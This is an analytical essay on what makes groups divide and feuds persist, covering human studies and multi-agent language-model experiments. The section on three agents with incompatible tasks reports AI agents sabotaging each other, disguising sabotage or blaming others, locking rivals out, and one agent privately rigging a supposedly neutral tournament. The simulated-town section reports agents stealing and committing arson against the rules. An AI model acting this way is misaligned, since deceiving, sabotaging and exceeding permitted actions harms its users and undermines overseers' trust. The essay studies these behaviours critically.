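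The psychologist Roger Brown called the Robbers Cave study the "most successful field experiment ever conducted" on conflict between groups (1986, quoted in Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*). Archives and interviews have since damaged that reputation. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that the staff supplied the matches for the flag burning and manipulated scores to increase the rivalry. Sherif's assistant O. J. Harvey had picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. He later told Perry that the staff let the Eagles win because some boys were homesick and might have left if they had lost. The psychologist Michael Billig had already pointed out in 1976 that the camp contained three groups, counting the adults who ran it.

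Sherif had tried a similar experiment in New York State the year before Robbers Cave, and it failed. The boys made friends before the staff split them into teams. Once the competition began, both teams accused the staff of favoritism. When one team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, its counselor called the boys soft. Some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other. According to a review of Perry's later book in Australian Book Review, Sherif suppressed this study, and Perry regards Robbers Cave as an attempt to confirm his theory rather than test it.

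The failed camp also had team names and contests that only one side could win, so labels and opposed goals together don't always turn groups against each other. Early friendships may explain the different outcome, but so may the choice of boys or the staff's greater experience by 1954, and the two camps differed in too many ways to tell which.

### Ethnic groups that fight and ethnic groups that don't

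Esteban and colleagues looked for the effect of objectives on a much larger scale in a 2012 study of 138 countries from 1960 to 2008. They tested the contest model in which conflict depends on polarization and fractionalization. They took their ethnic groups from James Fearon's list and used the distance between two groups' languages on the family tree to estimate how far apart the groups' objectives were.

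Countries with higher scores on either index had more conflict. With other factors at their averages, a country more polarized than four fifths of the sample had roughly twice the predicted probability of conflict of a country more polarized than only one fifth. Fractionalization had an effect of similar size. As the model predicts, polarization mattered more when the winners would gain something public, such as political power. The results also held when the indices were weighted by estimates of how cohesive each country's groups were and how much of the prize was public.

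However, the study is weaker evidence about objectives than it seems. Language is a rough guide to what people want from their government, but it is also a label, since people recognize outsiders by how they speak. Polarization also depends on the sizes of the groups, so a correlation with it could come from the sizes alone. A weak state might also have failed both to spread a common language and to prevent rebellions, in which case neither linguistic division nor rebellion would have caused the other.

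Fearon and David Laitin, whose model of policing within ethnic groups appears above, also estimated how often such groups fight. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 1979, they found fewer than three violent conflicts for every thousand pairs of groups that could have fought. Nearly all these groups had different names and customs, and many must have wanted the same land or offices, so neither different labels nor competing objectives usually lead to violence.

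The two findings are compatible. A country with ten ethnic groups has 45 pairs of groups, so if each pair has an independent 0.3% chance of fighting, at least one pair will fight in about 13% of such countries. A low rate of violence also doesn't mean that groups mix, since two peoples can live in peace for generations without intermarrying or voting for each other's candidates.

A 2004 study by Daniel Posner comes closer to separating labels from objectives. Colonial administrators drew the border between Zambia and Malawi through the lands of two peoples, the Chewa and the Tumbuka, with little regard for who lived there. Each people has the same name and customs on both sides. Yet villagers in Malawi were much less willing to marry or vote for members of the other group than villagers a few miles away in Zambia. Posner argues that each group is large enough in Malawi to be worth mobilizing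 as a bloc of voters, while in Zambia both are too small and support the same regional coalition.

The labels were the same in both countries, so they can't explain the difference. But they did help determine where the division fell in Malawi. Politicians there would have competed for power whatever their supporters were called, and the labels gave them a convenient way to gather support.

### Groups with nothing to compete for

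Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tried to find out how little it takes for people to favor their own group. He sorted schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, supposedly by their guesses at the number of dots on a screen or by which of two painters they preferred. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could give nothing to himself. The boys tended to favor their own group. According to *Truth or Tribe* (2026), which describes Tajfel's method, people show this bias even when membership has no material consequences.

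On one of Tajfel's forms, boys chose how many points to give a member of their own group and an outsider. The options ranged from 7 for the member and 1 for the outsider, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. The last option gives the member the most points but puts the outsider ahead, and the boys tended to choose options well short of it. A boy who picks 7 and 1 over 19 and 25 gives his fellow member 12 fewer points to keep a lead of 6. If people care about being ahead, a label alone can make two groups' interests opposed.

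Another explanation is that the boys expected something in return, since each boy's payment depended on what other boys wrote on the same forms. In 1993 David Karp and his colleagues told some participants that the experimenter had already fixed their payment. The favoritism disappeared among those participants, which suggests that people had favored their own group because they expected its members to look after each other.

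*Truth or Tribe* adapts Tajfel's design for LLM agents but groups them by how similar their personas are. That grouping can't isolate the effect of a label, because agents with similar personas may also have similar objectives.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave all agents the same objective and varied only the labels. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In one game, the agents elect a leader. Each round, every agent votes and sends its vote with a short message to two others of its choice. The whole group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In the other game, the agents vote members out by a two-thirds majority until only a few remain. No agent gains from being elected, from surviving or from the success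 of its own model family.

Some groups saw each agent's true model family, some saw shuffled family names, and some saw no names. To find out whether a group had split, the researchers recorded how often each agent adopted the vote that another had sent it. They then sorted the agents into clusters that tended to follow each other, and compared the clusters with the labels, or with the true model families in groups that saw no names. A score near 0 means the clusters are unrelated to the labels, and a score of 1 means they match exactly. The table shows the range of average scores across groups of different sizes and compositions.

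| What the agents saw | Leader election | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
| No names | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

The agents split along the labels in all 24 experiments that displayed family names, and in none of the 12 that did not. When the names were shuffled, the clusters mostly followed the displayed names rather than the models behind them. The groups still split when colors such as teal and coral replaced the names to control for bias toward or against particular companies. With colors, the score went as high as 0.95 when members voted each other out.

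The division hurt performance on the cooperative tasks. Groups that saw the true names took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Division can prevent a group from electing a leader, for example. A group with three agents from each of three families needs seven of nine votes to elect one, and no candidate gets more than three if each family backs its own.

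The agents may have been looking for a way to agree rather than favoring their own kind, since they had to choose somebody and the instructions gave them no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Voting out one color at a time is also an obvious plan when members have to remove each other. But the pattern also appeared when agents discussed hard science questions with right answers and elected a leader whose answer counted for the group. Groups that saw family names were about 10% less likely to get the answer right.

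These agents can therefore divide into groups even when they share an objective. The experiments don't show whether labels or objectives divide agents more, because all the agents had the same objective.

### What agents have seen their group do

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of a label from the effect of what an agent has seen. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies, most with eight agents in two groups. The groups had arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a record of what it gave and received. Each agent then made separate test decisions that differed only in the information it had.

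Chen measures favoritism as the points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the points it gives to the outsider, so a split of 8 and 2 counts as 6 and an even split as 0. The label effect is the increase in favoritism when an agent with no record of earlier rounds can see the group labels. The history effect is the further increase when the agent also has its record of the ten rounds.

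Chen found that in earlier studies of this kind, the agent couldn't keep any points, so it gave up nothing by giving them to others. Under that rule, GPT-4.1 mini showed a label effect of 6.2 points and a history effect of 0.4. When it could keep points, the label effect fell to 1.8 and the history effect rose to 3.8. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a sizable label effect when they couldn't keep points, and the median effect among those twelve fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. The history effect reached between 3.5 and 8 points on eleven of the fifteen models when they could keep points.

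Part of this shift occurs because agents that keep points have fewer left to divide unequally. Agents with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. In one of Chen's tests, they kept about 4 and the label effect was about 2.6. If they would have divided the remaining 6 evenly without labels, they gave about 4.3 points to their own group and 1.7 to the other, so their own group received 72% of what they gave away. By the same reasoning, the effect of 6.2 when agents gave up nothing by giving means a share of 81%. The label therefore lost less of its influence than the fall from 6.2 to 2.6 points suggests. Some of the growth in the history effect also comes from agents having more points to divide, because most models kept far less for themselves once they had a history.

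Chen's more convincing evidence comes from replacing the live games with written histories. In one history, each group favors its own members; in another, everyone divides the points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favors the other group. The table gives results for seven of the models. Its last three columns show favoritism after each history when giving points means agents lose some of their own, and when the labels are hidden but the agent still knows the other agents by name.

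| Model | Label effect, free giving | Label effect, costly giving | History effect, costly giving | Groups favored themselves | Everyone was even-handed | Own group favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
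| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All eighteen models favored the other group after seeing their own group do so, and favoritism was close to zero after an even-handed history. Fixed loyalty to a label can't explain either result. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. Karp's explanation for the behavior of Tajfel's boys is similar, in that favoritism depends on how group members treat each other or how people expect them to.

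GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism after live games. Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its societies produced an even-handed history with no favoritism for it to copy. When the history showed groups favoring themselves, Astra favored its own group by 5.6 points. A population of such agents might stay fair for a long time but still divide if a few members with other habits joined. Opus seems more resistant, because it followed its group's example much more when the group was generous to outsiders than when it favored itself.

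The label still matters in this account because agents use it to decide which strangers a history applies to. After ten rounds, most models extended their favoritism to newcomers who carried their group's label. When Chen hid the labels and gave the familiar agents new names, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Personal experience can outweigh the label. In one written history, a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favored the outsider, but the four smallest still favored their own group.

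Chen also tested whether agents would leave a group for a richer one. Eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted a free move, and six more accepted at most 10% of the time. These refusals seem to be only weak evidence against the idea that agents sort by interest, because moving gave an agent no money of its own, only richer companions who might give it more. The refusals also don't show much loyalty to the old label. When Chen wrote continuations in which the agents had moved, 14 of the 15 models favored strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one.

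Wording changed the size of these effects. When Chen described the task in plain prose, the history effect disappeared on some of the smaller models, so Chen makes the full claim only for the nine stronger models. Like Del Giudice and colleagues, Chen never gave the two groups different objectives.

### Threats in a simulated town

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, came closer to varying objectives. They placed 25 LLM agents with jobs, homes and personalities in a simulated town for three days and randomly divided them into Group A and Group B. They ran the simulation ten times under each of four conditions. In the first, they repeatedly told each agent that it felt the other group threatened its safety and resources. In the second, the threat was to its values and traditions. The third condition combined both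 threats, and the fourth had neither.

Agents who believed in a material threat committed more hostile acts, such as shouting at members of the other group or disrupting a meeting. The estimated effect was about twice that of a threat to values (0.33 against 0.16 on the model's logarithmic scale). When agents believed in both threats, the threat to values added almost nothing to their hostility. The threat to values made agents think better of their own group and worse of the other, and this bias accounted for nearly all of its effect on hostility. A material threat also increased hostility directly.

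These results favor objectives over labels as the cause of division, since the groups were equally arbitrary in every run. But the researchers led the agents to believe that the other group was dangerous, without giving the groups anything to fight over. A false belief would have had the same effect. Agents in the calm runs were told not to feel threatened, so those runs don't show what a label does on its own.

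The researchers used a model from the French company Mistral because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to act with hostility in early trials or suppressed it entirely. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how more restrained models would behave. Hostility fell after friendly contact between the groups, even though the researchers kept repeating the threat. At Robbers Cave, meals and films did not reduce hostility. However, the researchers did not arrange the contact in the simulated town, so the agents who sought it may already have been less hostile.

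### Whether language models repeat what they have read

Language models have almost certainly been trained on accounts of Tajfel's experiments and Robbers Cave, and might simply be reproducing the results. This objection arose over experiments on naming conventions, in which pairs of models earned points by picking the same name and whole populations gradually settled on one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the instructions to 14 models and asked what they resembled. Most identified a coordination game and the best move after a success, which was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that an observer can't distinguish a convention agents developed from one they reproduced from their training data.

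*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, by the original researchers (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), argues that recognizing the game doesn't tell a model which name will win. The models also assumed they were playing with a single partner. If each had followed the strategy it described as best, keeping the first name that worked, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would never have agreed. In the experiments, small groups of agents that always used another name could also overturn an established one, which wouldn't be expected if the models were repeating a memorized outcome.

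Chen answers the objection more directly for group favoritism. A model repeating Tajfel's result would favor its own group, but every model favored the other group when its own group had done so. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not a broader one. Psychologists have also published a lot about conformity, and a model trained on their work will have learned that people tend to copy those around them. The models may also infer what result the experimenter expects when a prompt contains little besides group names and points.

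A company whose agents waste time because they split by model name can hide the names, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend, whether or not the agents learned the habit from textbooks. The objection matters more to researchers who hope to learn about human groups, since the agents may only be repeating what they learned from earlier studies. People can also learn from research, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to play coordination games as theory predicts.

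### Varying objectives and labels separately

A better test would give agents different objectives that don't match their labels. Suppose twelve agents share a budget. Six are labeled Blue and six Gold. Within each color, three want to build a bridge and three want to build a school. In every round, each agent chooses a partner. An agent that chose at random would pick one of its own color 5 times in 11, and one with its own goal equally often. Blues who want the bridge will work with Golds who also want it if agents group by objective, and with Blues who want the school if agents group by label. The measure that Del Giudice and colleagues used could compare the resulting groups with the colors and then with the goals.

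An experiment could also measure how many points a shared label is worth to an agent. Suppose the agent must choose between a partner of another color who shares its goal, with whom it earns 10 points, and a partner of its own color who has the other goal, with whom it earns 10 − g. At g = 0, as in most earlier studies, it earns the same with either partner. If the agent stays with its own color until g reaches 3, the label is worth about 3 points to it.

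In some runs the agents should see each other's goals, and in others only each other's color labels. When goals are hidden, color can be a reasonable basis for guessing them. Agents that sort by color only in those runs are probably looking for partners who want the same thing. If they accept a worse outcome to stay with their own color even when every goal is visible, the label itself matters to them.

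To find out when separation turns into conflict, the researchers could make the budget large enough for both projects in half of the runs and for only one in the rest. They could also let agents pay to destroy other agents' points. If objectives cause the hostility, agents should attack mainly when the budget is short, and mainly those with the other goal. Chen's results mean the researchers would also have to control what the agents have seen before, for example by starting every run with the same even-handed history. Running the same design with people would help show which results are specific to language models.

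Halfway through some runs, the researchers could give some agents in each color the opposite goal without changing any colors. In other runs, they could change the colors but not the goals. Agents that group by objective should find new partners when the goals change, and agents that group by label should do so when the colors change. Some agents may keep their old partners after either change, which would mean that their choices depend more on the particular partner than on goals or colors.

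## Whether conflict lasts once it has begun

At Robbers Cave, boys who had raided each other's cabins made friends before the three-week camp ended. A rebellion by the Nagas and other peoples of northeast India began in 1952 and was still going in 2000.

A conflict may last only because its original cause does. Two countries, for example, may fight over a valley for a century because both still want it. If a conflict outlasts its original cause, something else must be sustaining it, perhaps a habit of retaliation, distrust that nobody tests, or the lack of any deal that both sides would keep.

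### How one mistake can become a feud

Suppose A and B repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma and both play tit for tat, each copying the other's last move. In round 2, A defects by mistake.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
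| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

A and B keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. The same thing happens if A cooperates in round 2 but B misreads the move as a defection. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may make matters worse. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, both then defect in every round. When each player does the opposite of what it intends in 1% of rounds, they end up cooperating with each other in only a quarter of rounds. They average 2.25, which is what they would get by choosing each move with a coin toss.

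A patient player could do better by ending the feud alone. If B forgives A in round 3, both cooperate from then on, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) to B, where δ is the discount factor. Retaliating gives B 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Forgiving is better if δ is above 2/3, and tit for tat needs a δ of at least 2/3 to deter cheating in the first place. Players patient enough for tit for tat to deter cheating are therefore patient enough to gain from breaking the cycle, and they stay in it only because they follow the rule exactly. If players instead punish forever after one defection, a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1 and does not change the opponent's behavior, so both keep defecting out of self-interest.

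Occasional forgiveness ends the alternating feud. Suppose each player overlooks one defection in five, chosen at random. A feud then stops after four retaliations on average, and with the same 1% rate of mistakes the players average about 2.95. Cheating still leaves patient players worse off. A player who always defects averages 1.8. One who cheats once and then cooperates gains 2 immediately but loses an average of 2.4 in the next round, which is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.83. More forgiveness would end feuds sooner, but players would have to be more patient for the threat of retaliation to deter them.

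### What each side learns about the other

A mistake can do more damage when people take it as evidence of the other side's character than when they react only to the act itself. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups whose members are replaced over time and know little about the past. Neither group knows whether the other's members will always be hostile, and each sometimes mistakes a friendly act for a hostile one. Such a mistake can start a spiral of hostility, but the spiral eventually breaks down because people come to suspect that it began by accident.

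A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that the other group is incurably hostile. Between peaceful groups, a misunderstanding has a 5% chance of starting a feud in any period, and the feud then continues. If the groups have only just met, seeing a hostile act raises the newcomer's estimate from 10% to 69%. If they have been neighbors for 50 periods, even peaceful groups would probably be feuding by now, so the same act raises it only to 11%, and the newcomer may as well try a friendly move. This reasoning depends on the newcomer not knowing how the feud began, and it would not hold in a group that taught its children that the other side had started the feud on purpose.

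Distrust can also keep each side from learning whether the other would cooperate. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models a repeated security dilemma, where each side arms because it fears the other, which can lead to lasting traps as well as spirals and cycles. The stag hunt is a simple example of a trap. With the payoffs used earlier, a hunter should go after the stag only if the other is more than 50% likely to come. If each puts the chance at 40%, both hunt hares. Each then sees the other hunting hares, but a willing partner who was distrustful would do the same, so neither has any reason to change its estimate.

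One hunter could test the other by waiting for the stag once. The hunter would lose 1 in that round but, if the other responded, gain an extra 3 in every later round, so a patient hunter should try it. A militia that tested its rival by laying down its arms might be destroyed. Distrust should therefore last longest where a friendly gesture is most dangerous to the side that makes it.

### Civil wars that last for decades

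In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) compared 128 civil wars fought between 1945 and 1999. A quarter lasted two years or less, and another quarter at least twelve. On average, about 2.3 wars began and about 1.85 ended each year, so unfinished wars accumulated. Fearon counted a war as over only after a military victory, a general demobilization, or a truce or agreement followed by at least two years of peace.

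He found five features associated with unusually short or long wars. For each feature, the table gives the estimated median duration of a war that has only that feature.

| Type of war | Median duration in years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coup or popular revolution | 2.5 | 1.6 to 3.8 |
| Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Territory separated from the capital, often a colony | 5.3 | 3.3 to 8.4 |
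| None of the five features | 7.7 | 6.0 to 9.9 |
| Rebels with income from contraband, such as diamonds or cocaine | 19.8 | 10.0 to 39.1 |
| Ethnic minority against settlers from the majority, or over local fuel and minerals | 23.9 | 13.3 to 43.0 |

Once Fearon took these features into account, a country's ethnic diversity, income and democracy did little to predict how long its wars lasted. Whether the two sides had organized along ethnic lines also made little difference. Every war in the last row of the table was an ethnic war, but other ethnic wars were not unusually long, which suggests that the contested land and minerals mattered more than the ethnic division.

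Fearon doubts that overconfidence explains long civil wars. After years of fighting in which little changes, each side usually understands the other's strength. He argues that they can't settle because the rebels can't trust the government to keep its word. Rebellions tend to start when a state is weak, for instance after an economic slump or a political crisis. The government would then willingly grant a rebelling region some self-rule, but it would have less reason to honor the grant once it recovered. Shifting power also makes agreements between states hard to trust, and it can prolong a war as well as start one.

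In Fearon's model, a war can continue even when neither side can win it. Suppose a region yields 100 a year and each side values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so that holding the region forever is worth 1,000. While the two sides fight, each gets 20 a year from the region after paying for the war, so a war that never ends is worth 200 to each. In peacetime, the government is weak one year in twenty, and the rebels can start a war only in those years.

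If the government takes everything whenever it can, it expects about 724, from 100 a year until the next weak year and 20 a year in the war that follows. It won't honor a deal that leaves it with less, so from next year on the rebels can count on at most the remaining 276, which is worth 248 today. Adding all of this year's 100 brings the government's best credible offer to 348. That is enough for rebels who expect 200 from war. But if smuggled diamonds raise the rebels' wartime income to 40 a year, they expect 400 from war, and no deal will hold. The war then never ends, although an even split of the region would give each side 50 a year.

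Settlers also reduce what a government can credibly offer, because a government whose supporters want the region's land has more to gain by breaking its promise. States fighting each other can make peace more easily, according to *Civil War Termination* (2013), because both keep their armies after a peace deal and can resist if the other breaks it. Rebels who disband can't resist, and civil wars last much longer on average than wars between states.

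The data fit this account but don't prove it. Fearon measured the patterns in the same wars where he had looked for them, and he wrote that he should have set aside a third or half of the cases as a check. Rebels relied on contraband in only 17 wars, and ten of those were still going when the data ended. Long wars may also lead to smuggling, since any rebel group that survives long enough may take it up. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004), in *On the Duration of Civil War*, found that wars were shorter when the prices of a country's commodity exports fell, which supports the idea that income keeps rebels fighting. But they also found the evidence consistent with the idea that military optimism keeps the sides from seeing a possible settlement, an explanation Fearon finds implausible for long wars.

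After allowing for the five features, Fearon found that civil wars became more likely to end the longer they lasted. His estimates imply that a war was about 60% more likely to end at a given moment in its tenth year than in its first. When he looked at all civil wars together, he found a slight tendency in the other direction, because the easy wars end early and leave the difficult ones behind. This evidence suggests that most long wars lasted because of what the sides were fighting over and how they paid for it, not because fighting had made peace harder. Contraband is a partial exception, since a war can create the smuggling business that then sustains it.

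### Rivalries and settlements between states

States that have fought once often fight again. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816, of which they class 63 as enduring, including the one between India and Pakistan. Goertz and Diehl (1992) found that over half of all interstate wars since 1816 took place within enduring rivalries. At the extreme, such rivals were almost eight times as likely to go to war as two states in an isolated conflict.

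This pattern doesn't show that one war causes the next. Suppose 100 pairs of states have a disputed border and each has a 10% chance of a clash in any year, while 900 pairs have no disputed border and each has a 1% chance. Even if no clash affects a later one, pairs that clash this year are about three times as likely as the rest to clash next year, because they are more likely to have a disputed border.

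Studies of how rivalries end also find little sign that they become self-sustaining. *Integrating and Testing Models of Rivalry Duration*, which covers 63 enduring rivalries, finds that they become more likely to end the longer they last. The most likely causes of their ending were domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue. Goertz and Diehl (1995) argued that starting or ending a rivalry takes a large shock, such as a world war or a civil war, but they found shocks to be only a "modest necessary condition". In the study of 63 rivalries, the results on shocks depended on how the researcher measured shocks. If a rivalry can end when a government changes, habit and distrust alone can't be sustaining it, although they may still delay its end.

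How long peace lasts after a war is another test of the mechanisms. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) studies the aftermath of wars between states and argues that an agreement can make peace last by changing what each side gains from attacking, reducing doubts about intentions and controlling accidents. Critics reply that countries sign strong agreements when they were going to stay at peace anyway. Fortna found that stronger agreements went with longer peace even after allowing for several other influences, such as how decisive the victory was. Demilitarized zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions all seemed to help. A demilitarized zone slows a surprise attack, and a joint commission lets a government ask about a border shooting before retaliating. Kane's *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (2024) reviews research on external guarantees and power-sharing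 for civil wars, where one side usually has to disarm.

Researchers can repeat the same conflict between AI agents many times and observe how it ends, whereas historians can't rerun these wars with the original dispute removed.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, and the software was on a fourth machine that they all shared. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 such episodes with each model. The design imitated behavior that Anthropic had already seen outside the laboratory.

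All the AI models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', and the sabotage became more aggressive as each side responded. Some agents disguised their sabotage or made it look as if another agent had done it. No agent had set out to harm anyone, but each saw its work disappear and took that as proof of hostility, much as in the models where a misread act starts a spiral of retaliation.

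Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: one agent ended the conflict by force, cutting off the others' access; all but one agent gave up; all three agreed on how to resolve the conflict, which counted as a truce; or time ran out before they settled. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its episodes in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

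Agents that made a truce had worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and weren't enemies. Many left notes in the shared files apologizing and explaining the problem, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. The models therefore differed more in whether they revised their first explanation than in how they began. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst, which Anthropic attributes to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

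In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing how well the software performed in each language, and to let the winner keep the software. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust, and in its private reasoning called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It won, and the other two conceded. Powell pointed out that a contest for an indivisible prize settles a dispute only if something binds the loser. Only their own agreement bound these losers, and they kept it. By conceding, they abandoned their users' instructions, so the peaceful outcome was not necessarily what every user wanted.

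More capable models did not show restraint from the start. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before looking for a better solution. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the winner later reversed the lockout and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that capability and cooperativeness are separate, and that a more capable model can act forcefully sooner. The 98% figure is consistent with this view because it measures only how episodes ended.

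The truces are good evidence that conflict between AI agents can stop while their tasks remain incompatible. They are weaker evidence about agents whose objectives are truly opposed. A programmer's assistant can reasonably guess that nobody wants three assistants to wreck a shared system, and it can ask a person to decide, which two states at war cannot do. All three agents also ran on the same model, which may have made it easier for each to guess what the others would accept. Each episode lasted only four hours, too short to show whether a truce would survive a new misunderstanding a week later.

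Among the older models' failures, only the unsettled episodes show conflict continuing. When an agent locks the others out, it has won, and the open struggle may be over. In the unsettled episodes, the incompatible instructions were still in force, so the experiment didn't test whether agents keep fighting after the cause of the conflict is gone.

### Groups with opposed opinions

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) studied a milder kind of division. Each language model agent had an opinion score from 0 to 100, which it revised after seeing its neighbors' scores. In one test, two communities started at opposite ends of the scale. With ordinary instructions, the gap between them shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size in all five models tested. When the instructions gave agents confirmation bias, a tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe, the gap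 did not change.

Yang also checked whether a strongly opinionated agent would move further away from a hostile neighbor, and none of the models did. This is compatible with the trust experiments by Caticha and colleagues, because they told their model how reliable each speaker had been, while Yang's agents had no such record. Opposed opinions alone may not push agents apart if they have no reason to distrust each other.

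In the test with two communities, agents exchanged numbers and converged. When groups of six argued in ordinary language instead, the Claude and GPT models reached near agreement, but the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models stayed far apart. DeepSeek had been the easiest to influence with a single neighbor's number, so its behavior in pairs was a poor guide to its behavior in a group.

Agreement can also come from the models' training rather than from discussion. On debatable questions such as remote work, the groups settled near the average of their starting opinions. But when the question was whether the Earth is flat, some models moved to the answer they had learned in training, whatever opinions they started the discussion with. A researcher who saw only the final agreement might wrongly attribute it to the discussion.

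Yang's groups had six to ten members and talked for a few rounds, with nothing at stake. The frozen communities show that bias is enough to sustain a division, but the researcher supplied the bias, so they don't show that agents would develop it during a conflict.

### Simulated societies

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a much longer experiment, drew more attention. It put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had to keep up their energy to survive and could vote on laws. They could also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade it. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

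In the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and none committed a crime. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents in the Grok 4.1 Fast town committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. Gemini 3 Flash's agents all survived, but they committed crimes at a steady rate to the end, 683 in all, according to the news outlet SAN. GPT-5-mini's agents were peaceful but all died. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then leveled off, and three agents survived.

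The Gemini town, where conflict appeared never to stop, and the mixed town, where it appeared to fade, show little about whether conflict lasts. The researchers varied the model but not the agents' objectives, and they never removed whatever the agents were fighting over. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 recorded offenses. One of them later cast the deciding vote for its own deletion, and most of the other residents died, so the crime wave may have ended because fewer agents were left to commit crimes.

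Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of only Grok agents, but in 0.4% in a town shared with other models. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbors restrained them. Another possible explanation is that Grok agents retaliate readily and a feud needs two agents that do. The published figures come from one run of each town. Repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, but the exact numbers varied, and with three Grok agents in the mixed town, chance could account for some of the difference. Akkil and colleagues call their observations illustrations and make no causal claims about the models, although SAN reported that the findings prove that safety depends on an agent's surroundings. They also chose cheaper models over each company's best.

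### What a test of persistence would need

A proper test of whether conflict lasts would start a conflict and then remove its cause. For example, two teams of agents could share a computer too small for both their jobs. Once they had fought over it, the researchers would enlarge it so that both jobs fit. Control teams would have the larger computer from the start. If the teams that began with the smaller computer kept sabotaging each other more than the control teams did, the extra sabotage would be persistent conflict.

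The researchers would have to watch for much longer than a typical feud lasts. If feuds last 20 rounds on average and are equally likely to end in any round, about 5% will still be going after 60 rounds, so a shorter test couldn't reliably tell a slow recovery from a permanent feud. Checking whether a truce will last takes even longer. A truce with a 1% chance of collapsing in each round has an 82% chance of surviving 20 rounds but a 5% chance of surviving 300.

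The experiment should vary the factors that the different explanations emphasize. Only some agents would remember the earlier fight, since Chen found that history drives favoritism. In some runs, researchers would garble a few messages to see whether accidents restart old feuds. They could also vary whether agents can make binding promises, whether a human will settle disputes on request, and whether both teams run on the same model. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations. With nine pairs of teams in each, researchers could compare 144 pairs with and 144 without any one condition. That would usually be enough to detect whether the condition raised the share of lasting conflicts from 5% to 15%. Measuring how the conditions interact would take more pairs.

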